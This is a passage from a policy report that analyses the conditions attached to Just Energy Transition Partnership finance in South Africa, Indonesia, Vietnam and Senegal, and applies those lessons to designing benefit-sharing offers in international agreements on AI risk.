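Some finance depends on buying from the donor's own companies, most clearly Spain's $1.89 billion of export credits for South Africa. The Institute for Economic Justice warned in *Towards a Just Energy Transition* (2022) that the choice of finance would affect South Africa's policy of making more renewable equipment at home. Donors can also help their own companies without such a rule. A $120 million Japanese credit line to a Vietnamese bank is also meant to help Japanese companies in Vietnam get renewable electricity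 for their supply chains, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *JBIC provides $120 million green financing for energy transition in Vietnam*.

Finally, some public money depends on private money. Karg, Gupta and Chen found that at least $4 billion of the investment pledged to Vietnam was for projects led by private companies. If no company proposes a suitable project, that money is not paid out.

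A few conditions fit none of these types. The $2 billion in British and American guarantees for Indonesia would take effect only once the country reached the World Bank's limit on lending to a single borrower. Indonesia had never reached that limit, so a fifth of the public package consisted of guarantees for loans the country might not have needed.

### Paying for reforms

The World Bank's *South Africa Sustainable and Low-Carbon Energy Transition Development Policy Loan* (2023) shows how a policy-based loan works. Before it was paid, the government had to complete eight reforms it had agreed with the Bank, which the Bank calls "prior actions". The regulator had to license the new grid company, and the energy ministry had to send Parliament a bill to open the electricity market. Other reforms concerned Eskom's debt, free electricity for poor households, private investment in renewables and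 the carbon tax, but none of the eight required South Africa to close a coal plant.

The regulator approved the licence in July 2023, two months before the date of the Bank's loan document. The Bank was therefore paying for something South Africa had already done, which protected the Bank from a broken promise but limited what it could demand later. The loan document set targets for March 2025, including raising private investment in new renewable plants from R1.5 billion to R55 billion (about $2.9 billion), but South Africa would not have to return the money if it missed them.

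To reduce this risk, the Bank looked for a few reforms that would be "hard to reverse". The market bill was still risky because the government only had to submit it, so Parliament could have rejected it after the Bank had paid. The law passed and has been in force since January 2025.

The prospect of another loan also gives a government a reason to continue its reforms. Germany lent South Africa €500 million in 2025 as part of a third round of reforms, according to the National Treasury's *Treasury on €500 million public policy loan to support energy transition*. The World Bank's *South Africa Infrastructure Modernization and Job Creation Development Policy Loan* (2026) describes a fourth round, worth $1.5 billion, which covers electricity, freight and, for the first time, water. The Bank credits the earlier reforms with virtually ending power cuts for a year and a half and increasing private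 investment in renewable energy sixfold.

Those are large improvements, but the loans probably explain only part of them, because the government had been planning to break up Eskom since 2019.

The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank’s $1 billion loan to South Africa risks undermining just transition* (2024) describes the eight reforms as further privatisation. That is accurate about their general direction but too strong for the grid company, which remained state-owned. One of the reforms was a law giving Eskom R254 billion in debt relief on condition that it built no power plants on new sites and took on no new debt without the finance minister's permission. According to the Bank's document, this would complement the government's efforts to bring in private renewable generation. Eskom could hardly have afforded many new plants anyway, since the Treasury had given it about R110 billion in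 four years to keep it solvent.

Customers also paid for the reforms through higher bills. The regulator had raised electricity prices by about 40% between 2020 and 2022, and it approved increases totalling another 34% over the next two years. The loan's condition on free electricity was meant to protect poor households, but in 2023 just 23% of the households that municipalities had funding to help were receiving free electricity, and the Bank's target was only 35%.

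### What donors want for their money

The donors' best argument is that a successful reform can attract far more money than they could give. In *Joint article on Just Energy Transition Partnerships* (January 2025), Dodds, Latortue and other ministers and officials from six governments and the European Commission say that many renewable projects are "commercially viable with the right enabling environment". If so, a law that lets private companies build fifty solar farms does more good than a grant that builds one.

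Donor governments also have to justify their spending to taxpayers. Eskom was losing money, and a judicial inquiry had examined allegations of corruption there. A donor would find it very hard to defend giving such a company a large grant without asking it to change.

The argument that reforms can replace grants works well for wind and solar farms but badly for retraining miners or closing a plant early, which no market reform will make profitable. South Africa's government has also said it would struggle to attract private finance without grants to combine with it, according to the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. The reforms may therefore need grants to succeed.

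Dodds and colleagues also say that cutting emissions abroad will reduce what donor countries must spend on adapting to climate change at home. This makes the money look less like charity and more like payment for a service, in which case it is fair to ask whether it covers the recipient's costs.

### The dispute over historical responsibility

Recipient governments often start from a different premise, that rich countries owe the money. South Africa's Investment Plan says the costs of the transition should fall on "those historically responsible for the problem", as Csanadi and Helmeci point out. In his introduction to the Implementation Plan, President Ramaphosa called on the "historic and continuing polluters of the world" to meet their financial commitments.

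Yu (2025) argues on legal and moral grounds that partnership finance should come mostly as grants and that recipients should decide how to use it. The paper, *Equity and Development Considerations of Just Energy Transition Partnerships for Developing Countries*, was written for Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. Developed countries produced about two-thirds of all greenhouse gas emissions between 1850 and 2019. The UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement give countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that all must act but those with more responsibility and money must do more.

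On this view, most conditions are improper. A company that loses a lawsuit doesn't get to tell the winner how to spend the damages. The donors' own record makes the conditions harder to accept. The World Bank lent Eskom $3.75 billion in 2010 to build Medupi, a 4,800-megawatt coal plant. Yu adds that five rich countries, including the United States, Canada and Britain, account for 51% of the oil and gas expansion planned up to 2050.

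The argument that the money is compensation for climate damage is much stronger on who should pay than on who should receive it. South Africa emits about 8.9 tonnes of greenhouse gases per person a year, more than five times as much as Senegal. Poor countries that have emitted little and suffer a lot would have a better claim to compensation than a country that burns a lot of coal. The JETPs chose countries mainly for the emissions they could avoid, which makes sense for buying emission cuts but not for paying a debt.

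Csanadi and Helmeci say that this disagreement caused early distrust between South Africa and the donors and contributed to the failure of the talks with India. Indonesia and Vietnam put less emphasis on past emissions, although Indonesia's plan compares what the major economies have emitted since 1850.

Recipients also object on grounds of sovereignty. Energy policy affects jobs, prices and national security, and if it goes wrong, voters can remove the minister responsible but not a foreign lender. Reccessary, a news site that covers energy in Asia, reported that one Indonesian policymaker called the JETP "an instrument of control" that the G7 used to counter China's influence.

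If it was such an instrument, it did not work very well, since Indonesia cancelled the closure of Cirebon-1 with the donors' representatives in the room. Sovereignty also better supports a government's right to refuse a deal, as India did, than a right to money without conditions. A government can control energy policy without its people having any control over it, as the arrests in Vietnam made clear.

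### Who carries the risk

The critics mainly object to de-risking. Suppose a company wants to build a wind farm and sell the power to a state utility with weak finances. Its bank worries that the utility won't pay, so the government guarantees the payments. The investors keep the profit if everything goes well, but taxpayers cover the payments if the utility runs out of money.

Daley and Lawrie argue in *Why the world's most ambitious coal phase-out deal has failed* that this approach gives private capital the central role and weakens the state institutions that a transition needs. They link it to pressure to break up Indonesia's state electricity company and sell its assets. In a 2025 article based on interviews in all four countries, they also argued that investors end up choosing what gets built, so a profitable solar farm gets funded before a less profitable project that the country needs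 more.

There is good evidence that states are carrying a lot of risk. Karg, Gupta and Chen report that Indonesia has to set aside as much as $8.4 billion for government guarantees under its JETP. Foreign-currency loans add to that risk. A dollar cost about 15 rand when South Africa signed its agreement and about 18 by March 2025. This made a dollar loan more than a fifth more expensive to repay in rand, and the lenders bore none of the increase.

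The claim about profits is harder to support because, as Daley and Lawrie acknowledge, private money has not arrived on the expected scale in any of the four countries. The model may well favour investors, but it has attracted few so far, and the state has kept both the risk and the old coal plants.

Vietnam is also an awkward example for their argument. They cite it, along with China, as a country where strong state-owned companies managed a rapid clean energy boom, but its solar boom came largely from developers responding to generous fixed prices. The boom left the state electricity company with power it could not transmit and bills it was slow to pay. This was de-risking of a sort, and it led to the fast construction donors hope for, but also to public costs of the kind critics fear.

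The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, which supports a faster transition, argues in *De-risking Just Energy Transition Partnerships* that targeted de-risking can still help the partnerships grow. This is reasonable for transmission lines and wind farms, where a narrow guarantee may attract investment in a project that customers will eventually pay for. But de-risking doesn't help with coal closures. Daley and Lawrie are right that investors have little interest in funding closures, and the direct grants they favour would work much better there.

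Defenders of the partnerships reply that the recipients wrote the investment plans, and the recipients did have real influence over them. South Africa added hydrogen and electric cars, Indonesia protected its smelters, and Senegal's new government rewrote the goals it had inherited. The donors accepted all of these changes. But each plan is a list of what a country would like to fund, and each lender chooses which items to finance. Skills training in South Africa and the closure of Senegal's Sendou coal plant are in the national plans but short of money.

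### What 22 interviews found

Karg, Gupta and Chen describe their study as the first to compare all four partnerships from the point of view of justice. They analysed the four political declarations and the three investment plans available at the time. Between November 2023 and March 2024 they also interviewed 22 people: twelve from civil society, five academics and five who had helped implement the partnerships or given technical advice.

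They credit the donors with offering an unprecedented $30.8 billion in public money to only four countries, and they find strong political support from the recipient governments. But only 3% to 4% of the money was grants, compared with 42% of the Green Climate Fund's portfolio. They conclude that the many lenders and conditions seriously limit the recipients' control over the money, even though the recipients formally lead the process. One person involved in the work described the result as "lots of hundreds of projects and multiple schemes".

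The researchers are just as critical of the recipient governments. South Africa held its first official consultation nine months after it announced the deal, and participants in the formal process signed non-disclosure agreements. Indonesia first published its 300-page draft plan in English, which made it hard for affected communities to respond. In an Indonesian survey the researchers cite, more than three-quarters of respondents had never heard of the JETP.

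The choice of interviewees probably affected these findings. The researchers favoured people outside government because officials have other chances to make their case, so the study is better evidence of how the partnerships looked to people excluded from them than of what happened in the negotiations. The interviews also took place before the United States left and before South Africa's market law took effect. The researchers say they could not test whether the partnerships had increased renewable power or reduced coal use.

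Their recommendations show how hard it is to avoid conditions. They want donors to disclose loan terms from the start, give more grants and simplify their requirements. They also want recipients to halt all new fossil fuel investment in exchange for better finance, a stricter condition than any in the four agreements. Several interviewees wanted donors to insist on genuine public consultation, but another warned that this could look like interference in domestic affairs. Most people in this debate seem to object to particular conditions more than to conditions in general.

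### When it pays to comply

A simple model helps to explain why market reforms went ahead while coal closures stalled. The numbers here are illustrative and do not describe a real plant. Suppose a government considers only its own financial interest. Keeping its promise is worthwhile if

p × G > C

where p is the probability that the donors pay, G is the grant equivalent of the money, and C is the net cost of doing what they ask.

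Say closing a coal plant costs $500 million and donors offer a $1 billion loan whose gift element is worth $200 million. Even if the government is certain to get the loan, it loses $300 million by closing the plant, because most of the loan has to be repaid. If the government doubts that the donors will provide the loan, it needs a much larger offer.

| Probability of payment | Gift needed to cover a $500 million cost | Size of loan, if a fifth of it is a gift |
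|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| 80% | $625 million | $3.1 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| 25% | $2 billion | $10 billion |

The net cost also depends on what the country gains from the closure. If the government values cleaner air at $350 million, its net cost falls to $150 million, and the $1 billion loan is enough if the chance of payment is above 75%. A government that can't borrow elsewhere may also value the loan at more than its grant equivalent. But the electricity company usually bears the cost of closure while the health service and the public benefit, so the people making the decision may ignore the $350 million.

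Some reforms have a net cost close to zero or even below it. South Africa badly needed to end its power cuts, so opening the electricity market was probably in its interest even without a loan. A small gift was therefore enough, but it may have made little difference. Closing working coal plants during a power shortage was expensive, and the gift on offer was far too small.

The timing of payment creates another problem, even when the total gift is large enough. Suppose the donors raise the gift to $600 million and pay half of it before the plant closes. Closing the plant would then bring in only the other $300 million but still cost $500 million, so the government does better to keep the early money and postpone the closure.

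The donors could avoid this by holding back the whole $600 million until the plant shuts, but then the government takes the risk of not being paid. If it thinks there is only an 80% chance that the donors will still be willing to pay, the promise is worth $480 million, and it again does better to keep the plant open. A change of government in a donor country can easily create that much doubt.

Both risks turned out to be real. The United States withdrew less than two months after one of its officials had signed the donors' joint article, and the recipients had no way to make it pay. On the recipient side, Eskom kept postponing closures after South Africa had received the World Bank's $1 billion. The delays did not break the terms of the loan, since none of the eight reforms involved a closure, but they show that the early money did little to secure the closures.

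Splitting the deal into small stages would reduce what either side could lose at any one time. This is easier with reforms, which a government can carry out one law at a time, than with closing a power plant. A plant can run for fewer hours each year before it closes, but the owners still have to agree on compensation, and the workers still lose their jobs when it shuts.

### The fund that gives recipients half the votes

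The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, handles these problems differently. In 1990 its members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries meet their obligations. The money comes mainly as grants and covers "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory has to stop using a banned chemical, for example, the Fund can pay for new equipment and testing, minus any savings from the change.

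Developing and richer countries each have seven of the fourteen seats on the Fund's executive committee. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority within each group, so neither side can impose terms on the other. Developing countries still face conditions. The Fund pays for national phase-out plans in instalments, checks that countries have made the agreed cuts, and can reduce later payments if they have not.

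The treaty also addresses donors' failure to pay by stating that developing countries' compliance will depend on the finance and technology they receive. A country that can't meet its obligations because it received too little help can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other members can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have considered the matter. No JETP has a comparable rule. The treaty restricts trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stay outside, which gives them another reason to join. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the Fund had been agreed.

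In the model, the Fund tries to raise G to C, while regular contributions and shared control raise p. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing and using CFCs, the best known of the chemicals, and almost all met the deadline.

Doing the same for power systems would be difficult. Donors pledged the Fund less than $6 billion in total for 1991 to 2026, while South Africa alone says it needs about $98 billion over five years. Donors may accept equal votes over a fairly small fund but refuse them over one many times larger.

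The extra cost of changing a power system is also much harder to agree on than the extra cost of replacing ozone-destroying chemicals, which relatively few companies made and for which substitutes became available in most uses. The cost of replacing a coal plant depends on decades of fuel prices, electricity demand and interest rates, and estimates for Cirebon-1 ranged from $325 million to more than $8 billion. A solar plant may be cheaper than coal over its lifetime, so a strict calculation could put the extra cost at zero even though the country still can't afford to build it.

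A narrower fund might work. If it paid only for closing coal plants and supporting the people affected, as Csanadi and Helmeci suggest for the JETPs themselves, the sums would be closer to those the Multilateral Fund has handled. Donors and recipients would still have to agree on a fair price for a closure, but they would have a forum for arguing about it in which both sides had equal votes.

### Country platforms

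Governments and development banks have instead moved towards country platforms, the joint investment programmes that Simpson and colleagues expected to replace new JETPs. A UNFCCC (2025) presentation lists Brazil, Egypt, Bangladesh and North Macedonia among the countries with platforms modelled on the JETPs.

The term "country platform" is broad, and the JETPs fit most definitions of it. ODI's *Country platforms for climate action* uses South Africa's partnership as an example and discusses three tasks common to all platforms: keeping political agreement, coordinating public finance and attracting private investment. The JETPs differ from other platforms mainly in who starts the process. The G7 chose the countries it wanted JETPs with and made coal the main subject in three of the four. With other platforms, a government can choose its own subject and invite a wider range of lenders. Brazil's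 platform, for example, covers forests and industry as well as energy, and its national development bank, BNDES, runs the secretariat.

This could solve some of the problems that Indonesia's secretariat had. A national development bank already has staff, money and a working relationship with ministries, so it can prepare projects and negotiate with several lenders at once. Because the platform doesn't depend on one group of donors, it may also survive if one of them leaves. A government that has chosen its own goals is less likely to abandon them, since it probably expects to benefit.

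However, a platform doesn't change the terms of the loans. Each lender still answers to its own board and can earmark its loan or ask for reforms first. A platform also doesn't create grants, so closing a $500 million coal plant costs a government as much as before. Governments that are free to choose will probably propose projects that pay for themselves and postpone the expensive closures.

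## Benefit-sharing offers in agreements on AI risk

Some proposals for agreements on AI risk would offer non-leading states a share of AI's benefits in return for accepting rules. Non-leading states are countries that do not host the companies building the most capable AI models. No such agreement exists yet, so the evidence comes from the proposals, looser offers that governments made in 2025 and 2026, and the older bargain over nuclear technology.

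### What a coalition would need from other countries

Most of the companies that a risk agreement would restrict are in the United States and China, so a deal between the two would cover a lot, but it would leave gaps that only other countries could close.

| What the coalition needs | Who could provide it | What it would ask of them |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the chip supply | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Refuse to sell advanced chips and chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement |
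| Oversight of data centres | Countries with large data centres, or the power and land to attract them | License the operators and report large training runs |
| Inspection | Every member | Let inspectors in and share records |
| No routes around the rules | Eventually, almost every country | Adopt and enforce the same minimum rules |

Chips are the clearest case. The United States had to work with all four governments in the first row when it restricted chip exports to China, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI.

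Data centres matter because even a fairly small one could train a model large enough to regulate. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggested, as an example, that governments license any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips and any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 1,000 of them would reach that total in about 29 days. A developer avoiding the rules would therefore need only one such site in a country that had not adopted them. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it, so such a country could also become a base for using a stolen copy.

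National rules already differ enough to leave gaps. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the general-purpose AI they regulate. Fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold.

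The countries in the table have very different bargaining power. The Netherlands is home to the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, so it can demand a lot in return for its help. A poor country with few chips has little to withhold. If a coalition offered benefits based on how useful each country's help was, it would offer the poorest countries least. The JETP donors similarly chose most of their partners for the emissions those countries could avoid.

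### Market access for certified countries

Trager and colleagues rely more on trade than on payment. Their proposed International AI Organization would set minimum standards and check whether each government had adopted and enforced them. It would certify countries, while national regulators dealt with the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell chips to those countries.

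Aviation already works in a similar way. A UN agency audits how well each government oversees its airlines, and the United States can ban a country's airlines if that oversight falls short of the agency's standards.

The proposal's cleverest feature is that a country could have to enforce these trade restrictions to keep its own certificate. Members of an agreement would normally rather leave it to others to punish a cheat. Here a member that failed to act would risk its own access, so punishment would be the default. Trager and colleagues admit that the design is fragile, because if one large market left, others could follow.

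The proposal by Trager and colleagues is much closer to Nordhaus's climate club than a JETP is, since it penalises countries that stay out. The size of the penalty varies, though. A ban on AI exports would hurt South Korea but not a country that exports no AI products. The chip restrictions would affect such a country only if it had planned to buy many chips. The proposal therefore adds some benefits for developing countries. The organisation could monitor companies on their behalf, which would save them the cost of building their own regulator, and it or a sister body would share safe AI technology.

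Other proposals give benefits a larger role. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop or buy AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves poorly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) would concentrate advanced AI development in one international laboratory and divide the benefits fairly among participating states. A later review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), treats reducing risk as the main purpose of an agreement and benefit-sharing as an extra incentive to sign.

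### What governments could share

Dennis and colleagues give the fullest account of what a benefit-sharing offer might contain. They find three motives for making one: to spread economic growth, to help countries develop and control their own technology, and to serve the giver's foreign policy. An offer made to secure an agreement on AI risk comes mostly from the third motive. That motive can conflict with the second, because a government that wants allies may prefer them to depend on its technology.

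The report divides the possible benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money. For an agreement that has to survive broken promises on both sides, it also matters whether the giver can take a benefit back.

| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power rented over the internet | Yes, at once | A user could train a dangerous model, but the provider can watch for this |
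| Chips | No, once delivered | The same, with less chance to watch |
| Use of a model on the company's own computers | Yes, at once | Misuse, which the company can limit |
| A model that anyone can download | No | Misuse that nobody can stop |
| Training for engineers | No | Small in most cases |
| Money | Only future payments | Little, unless the country buys risky technology with it |

Several of these are useless alone. To use chips, for example, a country also needs engineers and reliable electricity. About a third of the world's people lack a dependable internet connection. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow AI tools for health care or farming, which carry few dangers.

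That is sensible development policy, but it could repeat a problem of Indonesia's JETP, where most of the approved money was for metro lines. Cables and farming apps are useful and easy to finance, but they would do little for an agreement on AI risk unless someone tied them to it.

### The nuclear bargain

The usual precedent for such a deal comes from nuclear policy. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned the idea into an exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return, the treaty affirmed their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

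Dennis and colleagues suggest that the United States could propose something similar for AI and reserve the benefits for countries that commit to safe development and keep the riskiest models from non-members.

Almost every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although India, Israel and Pakistan never did. It is hard to say how much the treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology contributed, because many members had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them and many others did not want a bomb.

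Sharing nuclear technology also did some harm. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Dennis and colleagues add that the permanent division between countries with and without nuclear weapons has caused growing resentment.

A 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea ran into problems similar to those of the JETPs. North Korea froze its plutonium production, and in return the United States promised to arrange two power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and to supply fuel oil in the meantime. Many in Congress disliked the deal, and the reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on another route to a bomb, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then restarted its plutonium plant and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation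 Treaty. Each government blamed the other for breaking the deal.

AI would be harder to police than reactors in one respect. A reactor takes years to build and inspectors can count its fuel, while anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them in hours. The nuclear approach of handing over equipment and inspecting it afterwards would therefore suit AI badly. Letting countries use a model that stays on the provider's computers would be safer.

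### Offers in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, UN members asked the Secretary-General for voluntary ways to fund AI capacity in poorer countries. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* required him to consider an advisory body's proposal for a Global Fund on AI. The resulting report, published in July 2025, aimed to help every country reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

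A voluntary fund would have been hard to fill at any time, and it was harder while rich countries were cutting aid sharply. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) reports that the Secretary-General warned in January 2026 that the UN itself risked "imminent financial collapse".

In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched their "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in Nairobi. As with a JETP, they announced the large figure first, and UNDP (2026) describes a meeting in October to move the initiative "from launch to delivery". *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that it will start with five countries.

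The American offer is mainly a sales programme. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, which invited companies to assemble packages of chips, models and applications for foreign buyers. The federal government could support these packages with loans and guarantees, which would resemble Spain's export credits for South Africa. Earlier efforts were small. Dennis and colleagues report that between January 2020 and September 2023 the US Export-Import Bank approved less than $8 million to help countries buy American AI.

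China has made "shared benefits" a principle of its plan for governing AI. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 signatory countries (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Chinese companies also release capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

None of these offers appears to require limits on dangerous AI in return. They could make such limits harder to negotiate, because a country that already receives training, loans and free models has less reason to accept rules in exchange for them.

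### Where the comparison with the JETPs holds

Nobody appears to have used the JETPs as a precedent for an AI agreement, so the comparison is this report's own. The closest sources discuss energy transitions more broadly. eTrade for all's *AI and climate* applies the principles of a just transition to AI and mentions South Africa's coal communities. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* compares policies for spreading AI's benefits with those that protect communities from the energy transition.

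JETPs and AI agreements both involve a few donors and many possible recipients. Dennis and colleagues name the United States and China as the main leading states, so an AI agreement might have even fewer donors than the JETPs. Having so few would make a first announcement easier, but it would also leave recipients badly exposed if one donor left.

Donors would again have an incentive to announce the largest total they could defend. AI offers are even easier to inflate than loans, because a company can value its own computing power or subscriptions at full list price.

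Changes of government pose the same danger. In 2024 the Biden administration's Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million for training and access in developing countries. The next administration took office within months and soon withdrew the United States from the JETPs. Whether or not that pledge was kept, a promise of AI access would have to last through several elections to be worth much.

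Benefit-sharing offers on AI would also rely on private companies, much as Indonesia's package relied on GFANZ, whose banks controlled half of it but had promised very little. Private companies own nearly all the AI a government might want to share. A president can promise Kenya access to the best American model, but unless the company has signed a contract, the promise depends on the company's goodwill.

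An AI offer could avoid some of the JETPs' delay, much of which came from preparing projects. A power line takes years to plan and build, while a company can give a ministry access to a model in an afternoon. But fast access does not guarantee a benefit. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which found that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages and that countries also need expertise and relevant data.

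### Access that a government can cut off

Governments can also restrict access to AI models quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to get a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or giving any foreigner access to them, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export controls.

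Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. The government had cited national security but had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. DW reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

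The episode is discouraging for a country considering a benefit-sharing deal. Foreign users lost access for nineteen days because of a decision in Washington, and nothing suggests that their own governments did anything to cause it. Losing a chatbot for that long is a nuisance, but losing a system that runs tax collection or hospital records would be an emergency. The more useful the benefit became, the more a country would lose if its access were cut off.

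JETP recipients were better protected in this respect, but only for money they had already received. When the United States left, South Africa kept the American grants it had already been paid. A country given access to an AI model would have nothing similar to keep, because the provider delivers access day by day.

Revocable access is attractive to the coalition. Lenders could not take back the World Bank's $1 billion when Eskom postponed its closures, but an AI provider could cut off a country that expelled inspectors. The June order showed that a government can cut off access within a day, but it was imprecise, since an order about foreigners shut out Americans too. The certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would need a way to cut off one country without affecting the others.

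### The free alternative

A country will accept fewer conditions on an offer if it can get something nearly as good elsewhere. In 2025 Dennis and colleagues judged that most of the world could already use the best open models, and that these were relatively close in ability to the best closed ones.

The coalition's offer is weaker when free models are close behind the best one, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose the value a country gets from AI doubles every year as models improve, and that it would get $1 billion this year from a free model three months behind the best. Access to the best model would add about $190 million. If the free model were still worth $1 billion but a year behind, access would add $1 billion, and the coalition could ask for about five times as much in return.

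Open-weight models are a less complete alternative than this calculation suggests. Anyone can download one, but running a large one for a whole country takes many chips, and the United States and its partners control most of the supply. Computing power may therefore be a better bargaining tool than access to models. India's refusal of a JETP is a reminder that alternatives matter, since India had a large German offer without the coal condition.

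A risk agreement might also weaken the free alternative to the coalition's offer. If China joined and both governments stopped companies from openly releasing the most dangerous models, that alternative would fall further behind and the offer would become more valuable. Recipients could fairly object that the leading states had taken something away and then asked for concessions to give it back. Dennis and colleagues describe almost exactly this tactic as a form of coercion.

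### What restraint costs

Closing a coal plant is expensive from the first day, but a country gives up very little by promising not to train a dangerous AI model if nobody there could train one anyway. In the compliance model for the JETPs, the cost of keeping that promise is close to zero, so a modest gift could be enough. This is probably the most encouraging point for benefit-sharing in the comparison.

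But a promise that is easy to keep may also change little. The JETPs raised doubts about whether the donors' money was additional, and the same doubt applies here to the recipient's restraint. If a coalition paid a hundred countries not to do what they could not do anyway, it would mostly be buying signatures. It would get more for its money from rules on data centres, where a country may give up real investment, or on chip sales, where companies lose customers.

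What a country gives up by making this promise will also change as training methods improve. A model that only a few companies can build today may later be within reach of many countries, and a promise that requires almost nothing of them in 2026 could then become a serious sacrifice. Trager and colleagues expect to adjust their threshold of 10²⁴ calculations as methods improve, so a country would be signing up to a limit that others might later tighten.

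Countries would have to maintain restraint on AI indefinitely, whereas closing a coal plant is a one-time act. A single payment at signing would leave a country with no financial reason to keep its promise ten years later, so the benefits would have to continue for as long as the rules did.

JETPs also did not have to consider whether the benefits they offered would endanger other countries. A solar farm in Vietnam does not make Indonesia less safe, but a powerful AI system can help its user attack computer networks or develop weapons. Donors in an AI agreement would have to choose benefits that do not create the danger the agreement is meant to reduce.

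### Designing the offer

Four choices follow from the JETP record, and each has a cost of its own.

**Donors should state how much of an offer is a gift.** Perhaps $1 billion to $3 billion of Indonesia's $20 billion package was a gift. The total for an AI package could overstate the gift in a similar way. For example, a $100 million offer might consist of $10 million in training grants, $40 million in computing power and a $50 million loan. If the loan charges 4% for ten years and the country would otherwise pay 9%, about $16 million of the loan is a gift.

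Valuing the computing power takes more care because its price keeps falling. Suppose the giver promises a fixed number of hours each year for five years, worth $8 million a year at today's price. If the price falls by 30% a year, the hours are worth about $22 million in total. A country that can use only two-thirds of them gets about $15 million. The whole package is then worth about $41 million, well under half the headline figure. An independent body should make this calculation before anyone signs, since givers will want to use list prices.

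**One body should be responsible for paying.** Indonesian officials had to deal with more than 50 separate packages, and nobody published consolidated accounts. An AI agreement could have a single fund that signs one contract with each country, buys computing power and model access from companies, and reports how much it has been promised and how much it has delivered. If a company pulled out, the fund would have to find another supplier. Governments would lose some credit for their own contributions, and companies would lose the chance to choose their customers, so both might resist.

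**Donors should pay in stages, after someone has checked each step.** South Africa's early money did little to secure the later plant closures. AI rules are easier to divide into steps than a plant closure. A country could receive one payment for passing a licensing law, another for registering its advanced chips, and a third after the first inspection, then a regular payment for each further year of compliance. No stage should be so large that either side would gain by taking its benefits and leaving the agreement.

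Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has a licence much more easily than they can prove that no secret data centre exists. The payments would therefore reward visible steps, and the coalition would still need intelligence and chip records to find secret data centres.

**Agreements should protect recipients if a giver leaves.** A continuing benefit is worth much more if it is reliable. Suppose a country is due to receive $100 million a year, starting next year. Each year the benefit continues with the same probability q, and once it stops, it never returns. Ignoring interest, the expected total is $100 million × q / (1 − q).

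| Chance of continuing each year | Expected total |
|---|---|
| 90% | $900 million |
| 75% | $300 million |
| 50% | $100 million |

A fall in reliability from 90% to 75% cuts the offer's value by two-thirds, even if the annual benefit stays the same. Givers could make the benefits more reliable by paying several years' money into the fund in advance, accepting a notice period before any withdrawal, and using suppliers in more than one country. The agreement could also release recipients from some duties if the benefits stopped, much as the Montreal Protocol links developing countries' compliance to the help they receive.

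Anything that protects an honest recipient can also protect a cheat. Chips already in the country can't be taken back, whether the reason is an American election or a breach of the agreement. The agreement could therefore make a giver that changed its mind wait out the notice period, but let a committee with votes for both sides suspend benefits quickly if it found a serious breach. The leading states would have to give up the power they used in June 2026, at least for models covered by the agreement, and they may refuse to do so for the most dangerous ones.

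### Objections to benefit-sharing

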